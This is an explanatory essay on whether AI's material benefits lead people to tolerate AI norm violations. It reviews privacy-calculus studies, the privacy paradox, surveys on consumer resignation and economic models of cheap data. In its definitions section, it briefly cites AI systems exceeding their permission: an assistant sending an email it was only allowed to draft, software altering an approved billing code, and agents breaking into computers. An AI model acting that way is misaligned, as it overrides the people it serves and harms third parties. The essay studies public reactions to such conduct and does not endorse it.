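# Whether material gains buy public tolerance for AI norm violations

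## What does it mean for usefulness to buy tolerance of AI?

Public tolerance of artificial intelligence (AI) can mean that people keep using AI products, say they approve of them, put up with them unwillingly, or take no political action against the companies that make them. AI companies depend on some mixture of these, because their products consume scarce electricity, handle personal information and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Several industry leaders expect people to tolerate AI because it is useful. The strong version of this idea is that the public will forgive conduct it would otherwise object to if the benefit is large enough. Few researchers have directly asked whether this is true of AI, but economists, psychologists and political scientists have long studied similar bargains, in which people give up personal data for discounts, give up civil liberties for safety, or accept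 monitoring at work for pay.

### What company leaders have said

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has repeatedly used the phrase "social permission". At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend energy on AI unless the technology improved health, education, public services and business, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). In a memo to staff, Microsoft's *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, he wrote that the world has to succeed along with the company, and that this is how Microsoft earns its permission to operate. In June he told the *Wall Street Journal* that narrative alone would not be enough and that companies now had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission", as quoted in Fox Business'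 *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026).

In a post on X in August 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, attributed the public's negative view of AI to "a crisis of trust" (Fortune, 2026). He did not think marketing would help. He wrote that most people now find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

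Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further in October. He told Politico that the world ought to "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against hacks, scams and misuse, though he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

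These are different claims, and none is quite the strong claim. Nadella's Davos remark makes benefits necessary for keeping permission, but not sufficient. Altman was talking about what the world *should* accept, not predicting what it will. Amodei comes closest to a prediction, since he expects a benefit that people can see to restore trust, but he was writing about trust in general, not forgiveness for any particular act.

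All three also had mainly costs, risks and broken promises in mind. Heavy electricity use is a cost, and someone who objects to it will normally want to know what the electricity is for. A good enough answer may settle the objection. It is much less obvious that such an answer would do so when a company's product has lied to its users, and no one in this group said that it would. That is the claim that needs testing.

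### Norm violations, and two meanings of "autonomy"

A norm violation is conduct that people consider wrong whatever it achieves. This definition concerns people's moral judgement, not their behaviour, so it leaves open whether benefits buy tolerance. For example, a man can believe that lying is always wrong and keep buying car insurance from a firm that lied to him.

Three forms of norm violation matter most in AI. Deception is leading someone to believe something false, as when a chatbot claims to be human. Intrusion on privacy is collecting, using or passing on someone's personal information without their consent. Unauthorised action is an AI system doing something that its user, its developer or an affected party did not permit. Cases range from small ones, such as an assistant sending an email it had permission only to draft, to large ones, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in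 2026.

The same product can provide the same benefit with any of these violations or with none. At Davos, Nadella's example of a benefit was an AI system that transcribes medical appointments and enters the records and billing codes, so that the doctor has more time for the patient. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026), which reported the example, also raised the worry that an "AI eavesdropper" would listen for reasons to bill a preventive visit as a more expensive diagnostic one. If the patient agrees to the recording, there is no violation. If the clinic records her in secret, it intrudes on her privacy, and if the receptionist denies it, the clinic also deceives her. If the software changes a billing code after the doctor has approved it, that is unauthorised action.

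"Autonomy" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers and psychologists call a *person* autonomous when they control their own choices. An AI system can exceed its permission and leave the person's control almost intact. For example, if a travel assistant books a flight that nobody asked for, the traveller can cancel it and still decide where to go. A system can also stay within its permission while the person's control shrinks, as might happen to someone who lets an app choose his news, his route to work and most of his shopping. An experiment on whether people mind handing decisions to a machine is therefore weak evidence about whether they mind a machine that exceeds its permission. Altman ruled out a different loss of control, in which people in general lose the ability to stop AI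 systems. That is closer to unauthorised action on a very large scale than to one person's dependence on an app.

### Four things that "tolerance" can mean

Suppose a patient learns that her clinic has been using an AI system to record appointments and sharing the transcripts with an insurer. She stays with her doctor, who is the only one nearby. When a pollster calls, she says the recording is wrong. She does not complain to the clinic, because she assumes every clinic will soon do the same and nothing she says will stop it. A few months later, a local politician proposes a law that would require written consent, and she signs a petition supporting it.

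Her case separates four kinds of tolerance:

- *Continued use*: she still goes to the clinic.
- *Stated approval*: she gives none.
- *Resignation*, which means going along with something one objects to because one believes it cannot be stopped: this is her state of mind until the petition appears.
- *Absence of political opposition*: the clinic enjoyed this for a few months and then lost it.

A manager who looked only at the appointment book would count her as a contented patient throughout. The other kinds can occur separately just as easily. Her neighbour may approve of AI transcription without ever having met a doctor who uses it. Resignation is especially easy to misread because it looks like consent from outside. It also depends on the belief that nothing can be done, so it may end quickly once someone offers a remedy.

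Polls on AI already show signs of such gaps. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Fortune (2026), over 75% of Americans said they trusted AI only some of the time or rarely, although use was still rising. In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, respondents were eager for AI's promised benefits, but only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable when they cause harm, and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. These figures are only suggestive, because trust is not the same as approval. Still, people who want the benefits and also want to be able to sue have not given the sort of permission Nadella was talking about.

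The distinction also matters to the companies. Their revenue depends mostly on continued use, but permission to draw on a strained power grid, or to release a model without a regulator's approval, depends more on politics. A company could gain customers for years while losing political support.

### How researchers measure a trade

If a benefit "buys" tolerance, we can ask how much benefit it takes. Economists can estimate this from stated preferences, by asking people what they would choose, or from revealed preferences, by inferring what people value from what they do.

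Each has a familiar weakness. People can express a scruple in a survey without giving anything up. Real choices do require giving something up, but they show what a person values only if the person knew the terms and had an alternative. A patient who stays with the only doctor in the area, for example, may still value medical confidentiality. Inferring values from choices has been popular all the same. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, describe writers who concluded from revealed preferences that society does not value privacy much.

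When the trade involves money, there are again two quantities. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up something she has. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to obtain or keep it. Acquisti and colleagues point out that people make both kinds of decision about privacy every day. Someone who uses Tor, a browsing tool that hides online activity, gives up download speed to protect her privacy. Someone who hands over personal details for a discount is selling some of hers.

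The two figures differ for a wide range of goods, and WTA tends to be larger. The best-supported explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Applied to privacy, it predicts that people will be equally reluctant to pay for more privacy and to sell the privacy they have. Yet the privacy studies that Acquisti and colleagues reviewed had treated the two measures as equivalent.

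Whether to measure willingness to accept (WTA) or willingness to pay (WTP) depends on who holds the right at the start. If people are entitled to honest treatment and a company offers them a useful product in exchange for less of it, the relevant measure is WTA. If the company charges extra for a version without tracking, the relevant measure is WTP. Low sales of that version would be weak evidence of how much people would want in return for giving up a protection they thought they already had.

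Many violations have no natural price, and for these researchers often use a conjoint experiment. Respondents choose between options, or rate them, and the features of each option vary at random. Because of the randomisation, a feature does not systematically go together with any other, so researchers can estimate how much weight each one carries. They can then divide one weight by another to get an exchange rate:

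exchange rate = (weight of the violation) ÷ (weight of one unit of benefit)

Suppose researchers ask patients to choose between many pairs of imaginary clinics. Each extra minute with the doctor raises a clinic's chance of being chosen by 2 percentage points, and secret recording lowers it by 30 points. The exchange rate is 30 ÷ 2 = 15, so on average 15 extra minutes with the doctor make up for the recording.

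An average like this can hide people who would refuse under any conditions. Imagine two clinics that are alike except that one records in secret. If 60 patients in 100 refuse ever to choose the recording clinic and the other 40 do not care, those 40 split evenly and it gets 20% of the choices. Without the recording it would have had 50%, so the penalty is 30 points. The calculation suggested that fifteen extra minutes would bring the clinic level, but no number of extra minutes will win over the 60 who refuse, so it can never get past 40%. The ratio alone does not show these refusals, so researchers have to look at how individuals choose.

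A benefit can outweigh a violation without excusing it. Suppose secret recording lowers a clinic's appeal by 30 points, whether the clinic offers no extra time or ten more minutes. Patients are then weighing the extra time against the recording but objecting to the recording as much as before. If the penalty fell to 15 points at the clinic offering more time, the benefit would have softened the objection itself. Statisticians call this an interaction between two features. Forgiveness in the sense the strong claim needs should show up as an interaction, which an exchange rate alone cannot reveal.

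Conjoint studies have the same problem with WTA and WTP. Hann and colleagues used the method in 2007 to estimate that protection from errors, improper access and secondary use of data on websites was worth between $30.49 and $44.62 to their American subjects. Acquisti and colleagues credit the study with opening up the subject, but object that such analyses do not distinguish what people would pay for protection from what they would accept to give it up. If those amounts differ, the estimate cannot be the true value of either. More fundamentally, they worry that all of these methods assume people have stable preferences to measure.

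The kind of tolerance an exchange rate describes also depends on what respondents are asked to do. Their choices between products are evidence of what they would use, while their ratings of how acceptable a practice is are evidence of approval. Neither reveals resignation unless researchers also ask whether people believe they could refuse.

### Why privacy, surveillance and work are useful comparisons

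In all three settings, people gain a recognisable benefit but give up something they regard as theirs by right, and researchers have had years to observe both what people say and what they do. The settings differ in how easy they are to leave. A shopper can usually close the website, an employee can quit with some difficulty, and a citizen can hardly opt out of a national surveillance programme. If acceptance is similar whether or not people can leave, it is less likely to come from a feeling that they have no choice.

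The settings also differ in who benefits. A shopper who gives up data gets the discount herself, while monitoring at work may mostly benefit the employer. An AI agent may benefit its user by entering a stranger's computer without permission, and the user's willingness to accept that trade is not evidence that the stranger would accept it.

The comparison is weakest for deception. Shoppers, citizens and employees usually know that some deal is on offer, even if they misjudge it. Privacy deals are already hard to judge because the harms of losing privacy are often vague, delayed and uncertain. But a person whom a chatbot is deceiving does not know there is a deal to judge. Her continued use shows only that the deception is working, and she can react to it only once she finds out. By then the company is asking her to forgive something she had no chance to refuse. Unauthorised action falls in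 between, because a user may accept that an agent will sometimes overstep without having agreed to any particular thing it does.

Consent complicates the comparison further. A person who knowingly sells her location data has waived a right, so a buyer who uses the data as agreed does not wrong her. Evidence that many people make such sales shows the price at which they give permission. It probably overestimates what they would tolerate from a company that never asked.

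## Will people give up their own data for a benefit?

A benefit should persuade people most easily when they are trading their own data, since the person who gives up the data usually gets the benefit and can often say no. If a benefit doesn't persuade them here, it is unlikely to make them excuse deception or unauthorised action. Discounts, cash and convenience do persuade many people to hand over information, sometimes for very little, though in several studies a large minority refuses. It is harder to tell whether those who accept have weighed up the deal.

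### The privacy calculus

The standard account is the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh (2022), in *Getting the privacy calculus right*, trace it to Laufer and Wolfe, who wrote about a "calculus of behavior" in 1977. In 1999 Culnan and Armstrong applied the idea to companies that profile their customers, and argued that people share information more readily when they think a company's procedures are fair. Dinev and Hart extended it to online shopping in 2006. In their model, shoppers' trust and their interest in what the internet offers can outweigh the risks they perceive.

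In its simplest form, the theory says that a person discloses if

B > (p × L) + c

Here B is the extra benefit she gets by disclosing, p is the probability that something goes wrong, and L is what she loses if it does. The last term, c, covers whatever else she dislikes about the deal, such as feeling watched. Trust affects her decision mainly through p, since a person who trusts a company thinks a leak or misuse is less likely.

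*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. To get the better basket, participants had to give the AI three personal details, such as their gender, age and income range. There was a 30% chance that the details would leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more in the next round. The benefit of sharing, B, is therefore 35 − 20 = 15 coins, and the expected loss, p × L, is 0.3 × 30 = 9 coins. A participant who cares only about the average payoff should always share, and one who also dislikes the possibility of a leak should share unless that dislike, c, is worth at least 6 coins, or 12 cents.

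Only about half of participants gave up their data for a benefit. Doing so carried a 30% chance of a charge from a data leak. Uptake was about the same in a comparison group that faced the same chance of the same charge from a lottery, so many people seem to have refused because they disliked the gamble, not because of privacy.

Privacy began to matter when the odds were vague. Erlei and colleagues told other participants only that the probability lay between 10% and 50%. Of those facing the lottery, 56% chose the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preference data might leak and 34% of those whose demographic details might. Even at 50%, the expected loss is 15 coins, equal to the benefit, so nobody had a purely financial reason to refuse. The researchers suggest that vague odds made people pessimistic about the probability, which left less benefit to weigh against their dislike of a leak.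 Because so little money was involved, the experiment is better evidence of how people weigh such a deal than of what they would want for their medical records.

Kezer and colleagues tested the calculus on three sets of survey data, with 344, 561 and 1,131 respondents. They used response surface analysis, which models disclosure as a function of concern and expected benefit together and can test whether the gap between the two matters. In all three sets, people disclosed more when benefits exceeded concerns. In two of them, people who scored high on both also disclosed more than people who scored low on both. On a strict reading of the calculus, these two groups should disclose the same amount because the gap is the same, so benefits seem to count for more than concerns.

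### What the meta-analyses find

A 2017 meta-analysis by Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar pooled the results of 37 studies and found a correlation of −.13 between privacy concern and online disclosure. People who worry more share less, but differences in worry account for less than 2% of the differences in sharing. *Perceived risks and benefits of online self-disclosure* (Bauer and Schiffinger, 2016) combined 38 studies and found that benefits and trust increase disclosure by more than concerns and perceived risks reduce it.

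Bauer and Schiffinger looked only at disclosure to a crowd, as on a social network. Sharing is much of the benefit there, because someone who posts a holiday photograph wants other people to see it. Hardly anyone wants a contractor to read their conversations with a chatbot, so benefits may well outweigh concerns by less when a company collects the data for its own purposes.

The largest of these reviews, *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, appeared in *Information Systems Research* and covers 305 papers from three decades. It lists 24 proposed causes of privacy concern but only seven consequences, so the literature covers why people worry about privacy more fully than what they will do about it.

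Poorly matched questions may partly explain why studies find only a weak link between concern and disclosure. A researcher might ask people how much they worry about the internet in general, and then whether they share their location with one particular app. *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 privacy calculus studies published from 2018 to 2023, found such mismatches in 66% of the studies that reported no significant link between perceived costs and disclosure, but in only 32% of those that reported one. The true link is probably somewhat stronger than −.13, but the review doesn't suggest that it is strong.

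### The dispute over the privacy paradox

The "privacy paradox" is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how readily they give it up. Barry Brown of Hewlett Packard used the phrase in 2001, after noticing that people who worried about their privacy gave it away for things like supermarket loyalty points. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) recounts later examples. In one experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers bought from the cheaper of two online stores even when it asked for more sensitive information. When the prices were equal, they showed no preference for the less intrusive store.

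In a 2020 meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues concluded that the privacy paradox is real, because privacy concern had no significant direct effect on disclosure. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, dispute almost every step of this argument. They point out that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. A direct effect also leaves out any influence concern has by changing people's intentions. If worry makes a man decide not to join a social network, and so he never joins, the direct effect can be zero even though worry alone kept him from joining.

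They also found errors in the statistics. Yu and colleagues had rejected a model that included the direct effect because it seemed to fit the data badly. That model fits perfectly by construction, so the reported misfit had to be a mistake.

The overall correlation in Yu and colleagues' own data was −.063 (95% confidence interval −.120 to −.005). For perceived risk, as distinct from general concern, it was −.165. Dienlin and Sun propose treating any correlation between −.05 and .05 as too small to matter. By that test, the interval from Baruh's meta-analysis (−.18 to −.07) rules out the paradox, but Yu's is inconclusive.

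Dienlin and Sun have the stronger statistical argument. They are not neutral, since Dienlin and Baruh are also Kezer's co-authors. Their argument, however, refutes only a narrow version of the paradox, in which concern is unrelated to behaviour. Brown observed that worried people still share a great deal, which is quite compatible with a correlation of −.13. This observation matters more to a company that wants data.

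Cofone thinks people share their data mainly because they are uncertain what companies will do with it. Another common explanation is temptation, because the reward is immediate and the harm lies in the future. Cofone ran an online field experiment to separate the two. People who know they are prone to temptation should value a way of binding themselves in advance, while people who are unsure of the risks should prefer to keep the option of changing their minds. Cofone put a price on each, and participants' choices favoured flexibility.

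Cofone's account, in which uncertainty leads people to share data they value, is in tension with the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, where vague odds made people share less. One possible explanation is that Erlei and colleagues told participants the chance of a leak might be as high as 50%. Ordinary apps give no figure, and it is easy to overlook a danger that nobody mentions.

### The trouble with measuring intentions

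In many privacy calculus studies, researchers ask people what they would disclose but don't observe what they actually disclose. Dinev and Hart, for example, measured willingness to provide personal information. Researchers use this approach mostly for practical reasons. A questionnaire can reach a thousand people in a week, but to observe real disclosure, researchers have to get a platform to cooperate or collect the private information themselves.

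Surveys are convenient, but a respondent loses nothing by refusing to share her data, and if she has just told the researcher that privacy matters to her, she may also want to sound consistent. Most of these studies also question people only once, so, as Dienlin and Sun note, they cannot show what causes what. For example, someone who already shares a lot may play down the risk to justify the habit.

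Norberg, Horne and Horne reported in 2007 that people tended to disclose more personal information than they had said they would. Studies of stated intentions therefore probably underestimate how much data a company can get, though they may still be a fair guide to what people would prefer.

### Choices with something at stake

In the best-known field experiment, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) during the launch of a digital wallet. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen group a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends by giving false addresses.

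The experiment is better evidence that people will give away *someone else's* data for a small benefit than that they will give up their own, though writers often cite it for the second claim. The addresses belonged to the participants' friends, who may have shared the pizza but whom nobody had asked. A user who lets an AI assistant read her inbox also gives away other people's data.

The same students also chose between several wallets, which differed in how well they protected privacy. The order of the options affected their choices, often against their stated preferences, and more information about the privacy trade-offs did not help. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, found that even when the design did not push them, users accepted all cookies more than half the time, and many dismissed the banner without choosing anything. The choices in both studies do not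 look like considered trades.

Drivers seem to set a higher price. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American car insurer that offered discounts to customers who let it track their driving for a short period. The insurer had to offer large discounts to get people to join. Using data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, they estimated that the average customer would implicitly pay $93 to avoid monitoring, according to NBER's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). Some of the $93 may reflect the effort of driving carefully while being monitored rather than the value of privacy. Safer drivers were more likely to join, as the calculus predicts, because they could expect a better deal.

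Jin and Vasserman also calculated that the insurer would have made the most money by offering a bigger discount for signing up and then, once it had the data, passing on less of the savings to safe drivers. People may therefore not keep receiving the benefit that persuaded them to share their data.

*Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, each of which asked 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter, whether they would sell their account archive. In the first, 67% agreed to sell to university researchers. In the second, 62% agreed to sell to researchers or small and medium-sized companies. Those who agreed named a minimum price, and the sale was to go ahead only if a randomly drawn price was at least as high. Under that rule, sellers gain nothing by asking for more than the lowest price they would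 accept. Over 64% named a price within the suggested range, which never went above $2. No data was transferred, but participants learned this only afterwards.

These results only partly fit the calculus. Offering people money for their data, rather than asking them to donate it, raised agreement by 12 to 25 percentage points. Suggesting a higher price did not raise agreement further, and neither did a tool that removed sensitive information before the sale, although both should have helped according to the inequality. About a third of participants refused, most often because they wanted to know who would use the data and why.

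In September 2025, the app Neon paid people for recordings of their phone calls, at 30 cents a minute for calls between its users, and sold the recordings to AI companies. It rose to second place among social networking apps in Apple's American store. Within days, the news site TechCrunch found a security flaw that exposed users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon's founder took the service offline. Its brief success shows that many people were willing to try selling their calls for small sums. But they had agreed only to let AI companies hear the recordings, so their sign-ups don't show whether they would have accepted the risk of strangers finding them if they had known about it.

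### What users of AI assistants would trade

In June 2026, Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people at the AI company could review conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

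Zou then calculated the monthly price difference that would offset each feature. Avoiding human review was worth $11.20, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding human review was worth $15.24.

Taken at face value, $11.20 is not much. A company that lets its staff read conversations could make up for it, on average, with a product worth about $12 more a month. But Zou estimated these values only from choices in which the respondent took one of the plans. If someone turned down both because both allowed human review, that choice did not count towards the figure, which therefore leaves out some of the strongest objections. Nobody actually paid, either. The study also does not separate willingness to pay from willingness to accept, a problem it shares with the earlier conjoint studies that Acquisti and colleagues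 criticised.

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing was associated with a larger difference in tool use than one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that the problem is people's lack of information, not their preferences. That may be right, but people who want to protect themselves are also more likely to look up the policy, which could explain the association.

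Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users about a more generous offer. Would they give a chatbot access to their data in return for more personalised answers, or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month? Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral. The averages were:

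| Data | For personalised answers | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

People were somewhat more willing to give access to their email for the subscription than for personalised answers, but the average was still far below neutral. Answers varied so widely that some respondents must have been willing, so Tran and colleagues overstate the refusal when they describe it as uniform. The survey also dates from 2025, when assistants that work through a person's email were still fairly new, so many respondents may have had little idea of what they were turning down.

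The same respondents then judged scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with a third party. The stated purpose, which ranged from personalised advertising to assessing mental health and fighting terrorism, made no detectable difference to how appropriate they found the sharing. Collecting the data without telling them lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking for consent first. That is a small effect, and the ratings were low throughout, averaging 37.6. Still, if a worthy purpose increased approval, sharing data to fight terrorism should have scored higher than sharing it for advertising.

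Erlei and colleagues found a related pattern with small but real stakes. After the first round, they let participants bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in the second. The better basket was worth only 15 extra coins, so nobody had a financial reason to bid more than that. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 among those who had refused, so using it evidently did not mean they were content with the risk of a leak.

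Better terms can also attract users. *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2024 survey experiment in which 1,734 people in the United States and Europe considered Smart-Scan, an imaginary app that would read their email and help them write. Willingness to use it was 8 to 11 percentage points higher when the company stored the data in the European Union than in Hong Kong. Neither switching the app on by default nor describing the privacy risks more fully had a clear effect.

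Brandimarte and colleagues attribute the difference to Europe's stronger data protection law. Some of it could instead reflect distrust of the Chinese government, because changing the location of the servers changed more than which law applied. The researchers also conclude that better functionality alone may not win over consumers who have a choice. This is plausible, but every version of Smart-Scan offered the same help, so the experiment could not show how much more useful the app would have to be to make up for weaker protection.

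## Does taking the deal mean people think it is fair?

A shopper who gives a store her data for a discount may think the exchange is fair, or she may be resigned to companies getting her data anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish acceptance from resignation by asking people both whether they would take a deal and what they think of it, and many who would take the deal don't approve of it.

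### A discount at the supermarket

The best-known evidence is *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet at least occasionally. Of these, 91% rejected the idea that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Most also objected to letting a store monitor their online activity in exchange for free Wi-Fi (71%) and to a store building a picture of them to improve its service (55%). Only about 4% accepted all three exchanges.

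The interviewers then described a concrete offer in which the supermarket each respondent used most would give them discounts in exchange for collecting information about all their grocery purchases. This time 43% said they would accept and 52% said they would not. Yet 40% of those who accepted had not agreed that a store may build a picture of its customers to improve its service, which is a fairly similar exchange.

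Many people therefore agreed to open collection in exchange for a discount, but few thought a discount excused secret collection. Only 8% of the sample accepted the secret version, so at least 35% must have accepted the supermarket's offer but not the secret version. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since people may also trust their own supermarket more than "companies" and care less about information on their groceries than about other information.

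Acceptance also fell when the interviewers named things the supermarket might infer from the purchases. It dropped from 43% to 33% for whether the shopper tended to buy low-fat food, to 27% for whether she had children and their ages, to 21% for her family's health or her income, and to 19% for her race or ethnicity.

Turow and colleagues saw this decline as evidence that people do not weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits. For those who dropped out, it seems to show the opposite, since anyone following the privacy calculus should refuse once the loss is large enough. The decline does suggest that many people who first said yes had not thought about these inferences, which a real supermarket can make without listing them for shoppers.

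### Are people who take the deal resigned?

Turow and colleagues proposed that people give up their data because they are resigned. They counted a respondent as resigned if she agreed both that she wanted control over what marketers could learn about her online and that she had come to accept that she had little control. By this measure, 58% were resigned. Only 21% believed in tradeoffs, meaning that their answers about the three exchanges averaged to agreement.

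Resigned people were no more likely than others to take the supermarket's offer, which suggests that resignation did not lead people to accept it. The correlation between being resigned and accepting the various versions of the offer was −.01. Resigned people made up 57% of those who took the basic deal and 58% of the whole sample, which implies that about 42% of resigned people accepted it, compared with 44% of everyone else.

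Belief in tradeoffs predicted acceptance of the deal, with a correlation of .56. Believers were 21% of the sample but 32% of those who took the deal, which implies that about two-thirds of believers accepted, compared with 37% of everyone else.

This complicates the researchers' argument. They reasoned that because resigned people far outnumber believers, a person who gives up her data is more likely to be resigned than to be making a tradeoff she supports. That is true, but it does not show that she gave up her data *because* she was resigned. Resigned people could outnumber believers among those who took the discount simply because there are more of them in the population.

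Their more modest point still holds, because 68% of those who took the deal did not believe in tradeoffs by this measure. But the measure is strict. Suppose a respondent strongly rejects secret collection (scored 1) but agrees with the other two exchanges, which do not mention secrecy (scored 4 each). Her average is (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3, which is neutral, so she does not count as believing in tradeoffs.

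A supermarket discount may also be a poor test of resignation. Shoppers who refuse it lose only the discount, so even a resigned shopper can easily say no. Resignation should matter more when refusing means doing without a phone or a bank account.

Better information might not reduce resignation. The more respondents knew about marketing practices and the law, the more likely they were to be resigned. This complicates Zou's conclusion that users of AI assistants mainly lack information. Someone who learns how companies use her data may protect herself better, or she may decide there is no point in trying.

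### Resignation since 2015

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, put similar questions to 2,014 American adults in August and September 2022:

| Response | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects secret collection in return for a discount | 91% | 88% |
| Rejects monitoring on a store's Wi-Fi | 71% | 68% |
| Rejects a store's profile that improves its service | 55% | 61% |
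| Would take the supermarket discount | 43% | 47% |
| Is resigned | 58% | 74% |

This time, resigned people were more likely to take the deal. Among those who accepted, 81% were resigned, compared with 74% of the whole sample, which implies that about 51% of resigned people accepted, compared with 34% of the others. This fits the original theory better, although half of those who accepted also believed in tradeoffs, and a single survey cannot show whether resignation caused anyone to accept.

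The rise in resignation may be smaller than it looks. In 2015 respondents said whether they had "come to accept" having little control, but the table of results for 2022 uses "come to believe", which is easier to agree with. Most respondents also answered the 2022 survey online instead of by telephone.

Many resigned people still wanted political action. In the 2022 survey, 79% of respondents said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. Since 74% were resigned, at least half of all respondents must have been both resigned and in favour of urgent regulation. They may have thought that they could do nothing on their own but that the government could help.

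Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, followed how resignation developed over a longer period. They interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and returned to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023, by which time 25 remained. At first, participants thought apps needed access to their contacts, photos or location to work. Later, targeted advertisements and repeated recommendations made them notice the tracking, and some tried to confuse it or used separate accounts. They became resigned when they realised AI could draw conclusions about who they were by combining ordinary traces such as their locations, voices and prompts.

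By then, participants also saw their early permissions differently. A person who had let an app use her location to give directions did not think she had agreed to let anyone work out her daily routine. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own acquaintances. The last interviews were in 2023, so the study offers little evidence about today's AI assistants.

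Evidence about AI in general is less direct. In a June and July 2026 survey, 59% of American adults had used or interacted with AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 6% expected it to be good for personal privacy and data security, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. So some users must expect AI to harm their privacy or leave it no better. They may be resigned to this or think AI is worth it.

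The advertising industry has more encouraging figures. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Trust in AI Surges and Consumers Grow More Nuanced About Data Sharing* (2026) reports a survey of 1,245 American consumers, who had become more confident in AI and more willing to share data for convenience. The foundation has an interest in this result, but even its survey found that privacy concerns remained high.

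### Why data can be cheap when people value privacy

Economists have found a reason data can be cheap even when people understand the deal and care about their privacy. One person's data often reveals something about others. Once other people have shared their data, someone who hasn't has less privacy left to protect, so she will sell hers for less.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model this mathematically in *Too Much Data*. In their model, a person loses privacy to the extent that her data, or anyone else's, reduces the error in a company's guess about her.

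Suppose an app wants to predict the health of two sisters, Ana and Beth. Each would need $100 to make up for the app knowing her exact health. Her own data is imperfect and removes only half of the app's error, so if the sisters' health were unrelated, each would want at least $50 for her data.

But the sisters are alike. If the correlation between them is 0.9, Beth's data alone removes 40.5% of the error in the app's guess about Ana. Adding Ana's data raises this to 62.7%. Once Beth has sold, then, Ana's own sale costs her only another 22.2 percentage points, or $22.20. Beth is in the same position once Ana has sold. In general, the lowest price at which each will sell, given that the other does, is

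price = v × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ [2 × (4 − ρ²)]

where v is the value of complete privacy ($100) and ρ is the correlation (0.9). The app can buy both sisters' data for about $44.40, which is less than the $50 it would have to pay if it bought from only one of them.

Each sister receives $22.20 but loses privacy worth $62.70, so she is $40.50 worse off than if neither had sold. An outsider who saw only the price would underestimate how much she values her privacy.

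The sale can also go ahead when the data is worth less to the app than to the sisters. Suppose complete knowledge of each sister is worth $60 to the app. The app would not buy data from an unrelated person who wanted $50, because removing half of the error is worth only $30. But it would pay the two sisters $44.40 in total and gain 2 × 0.627 × $60, or about $75.

The sisters could avoid this by both refusing. Neither would then want to be the first to sell at $22.20, because a lone seller gives up $50 worth of privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when more than one outcome is stable, the company gets the one it prefers. That may be reasonable for a large platform dealing with millions of strangers who cannot coordinate. They also show that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

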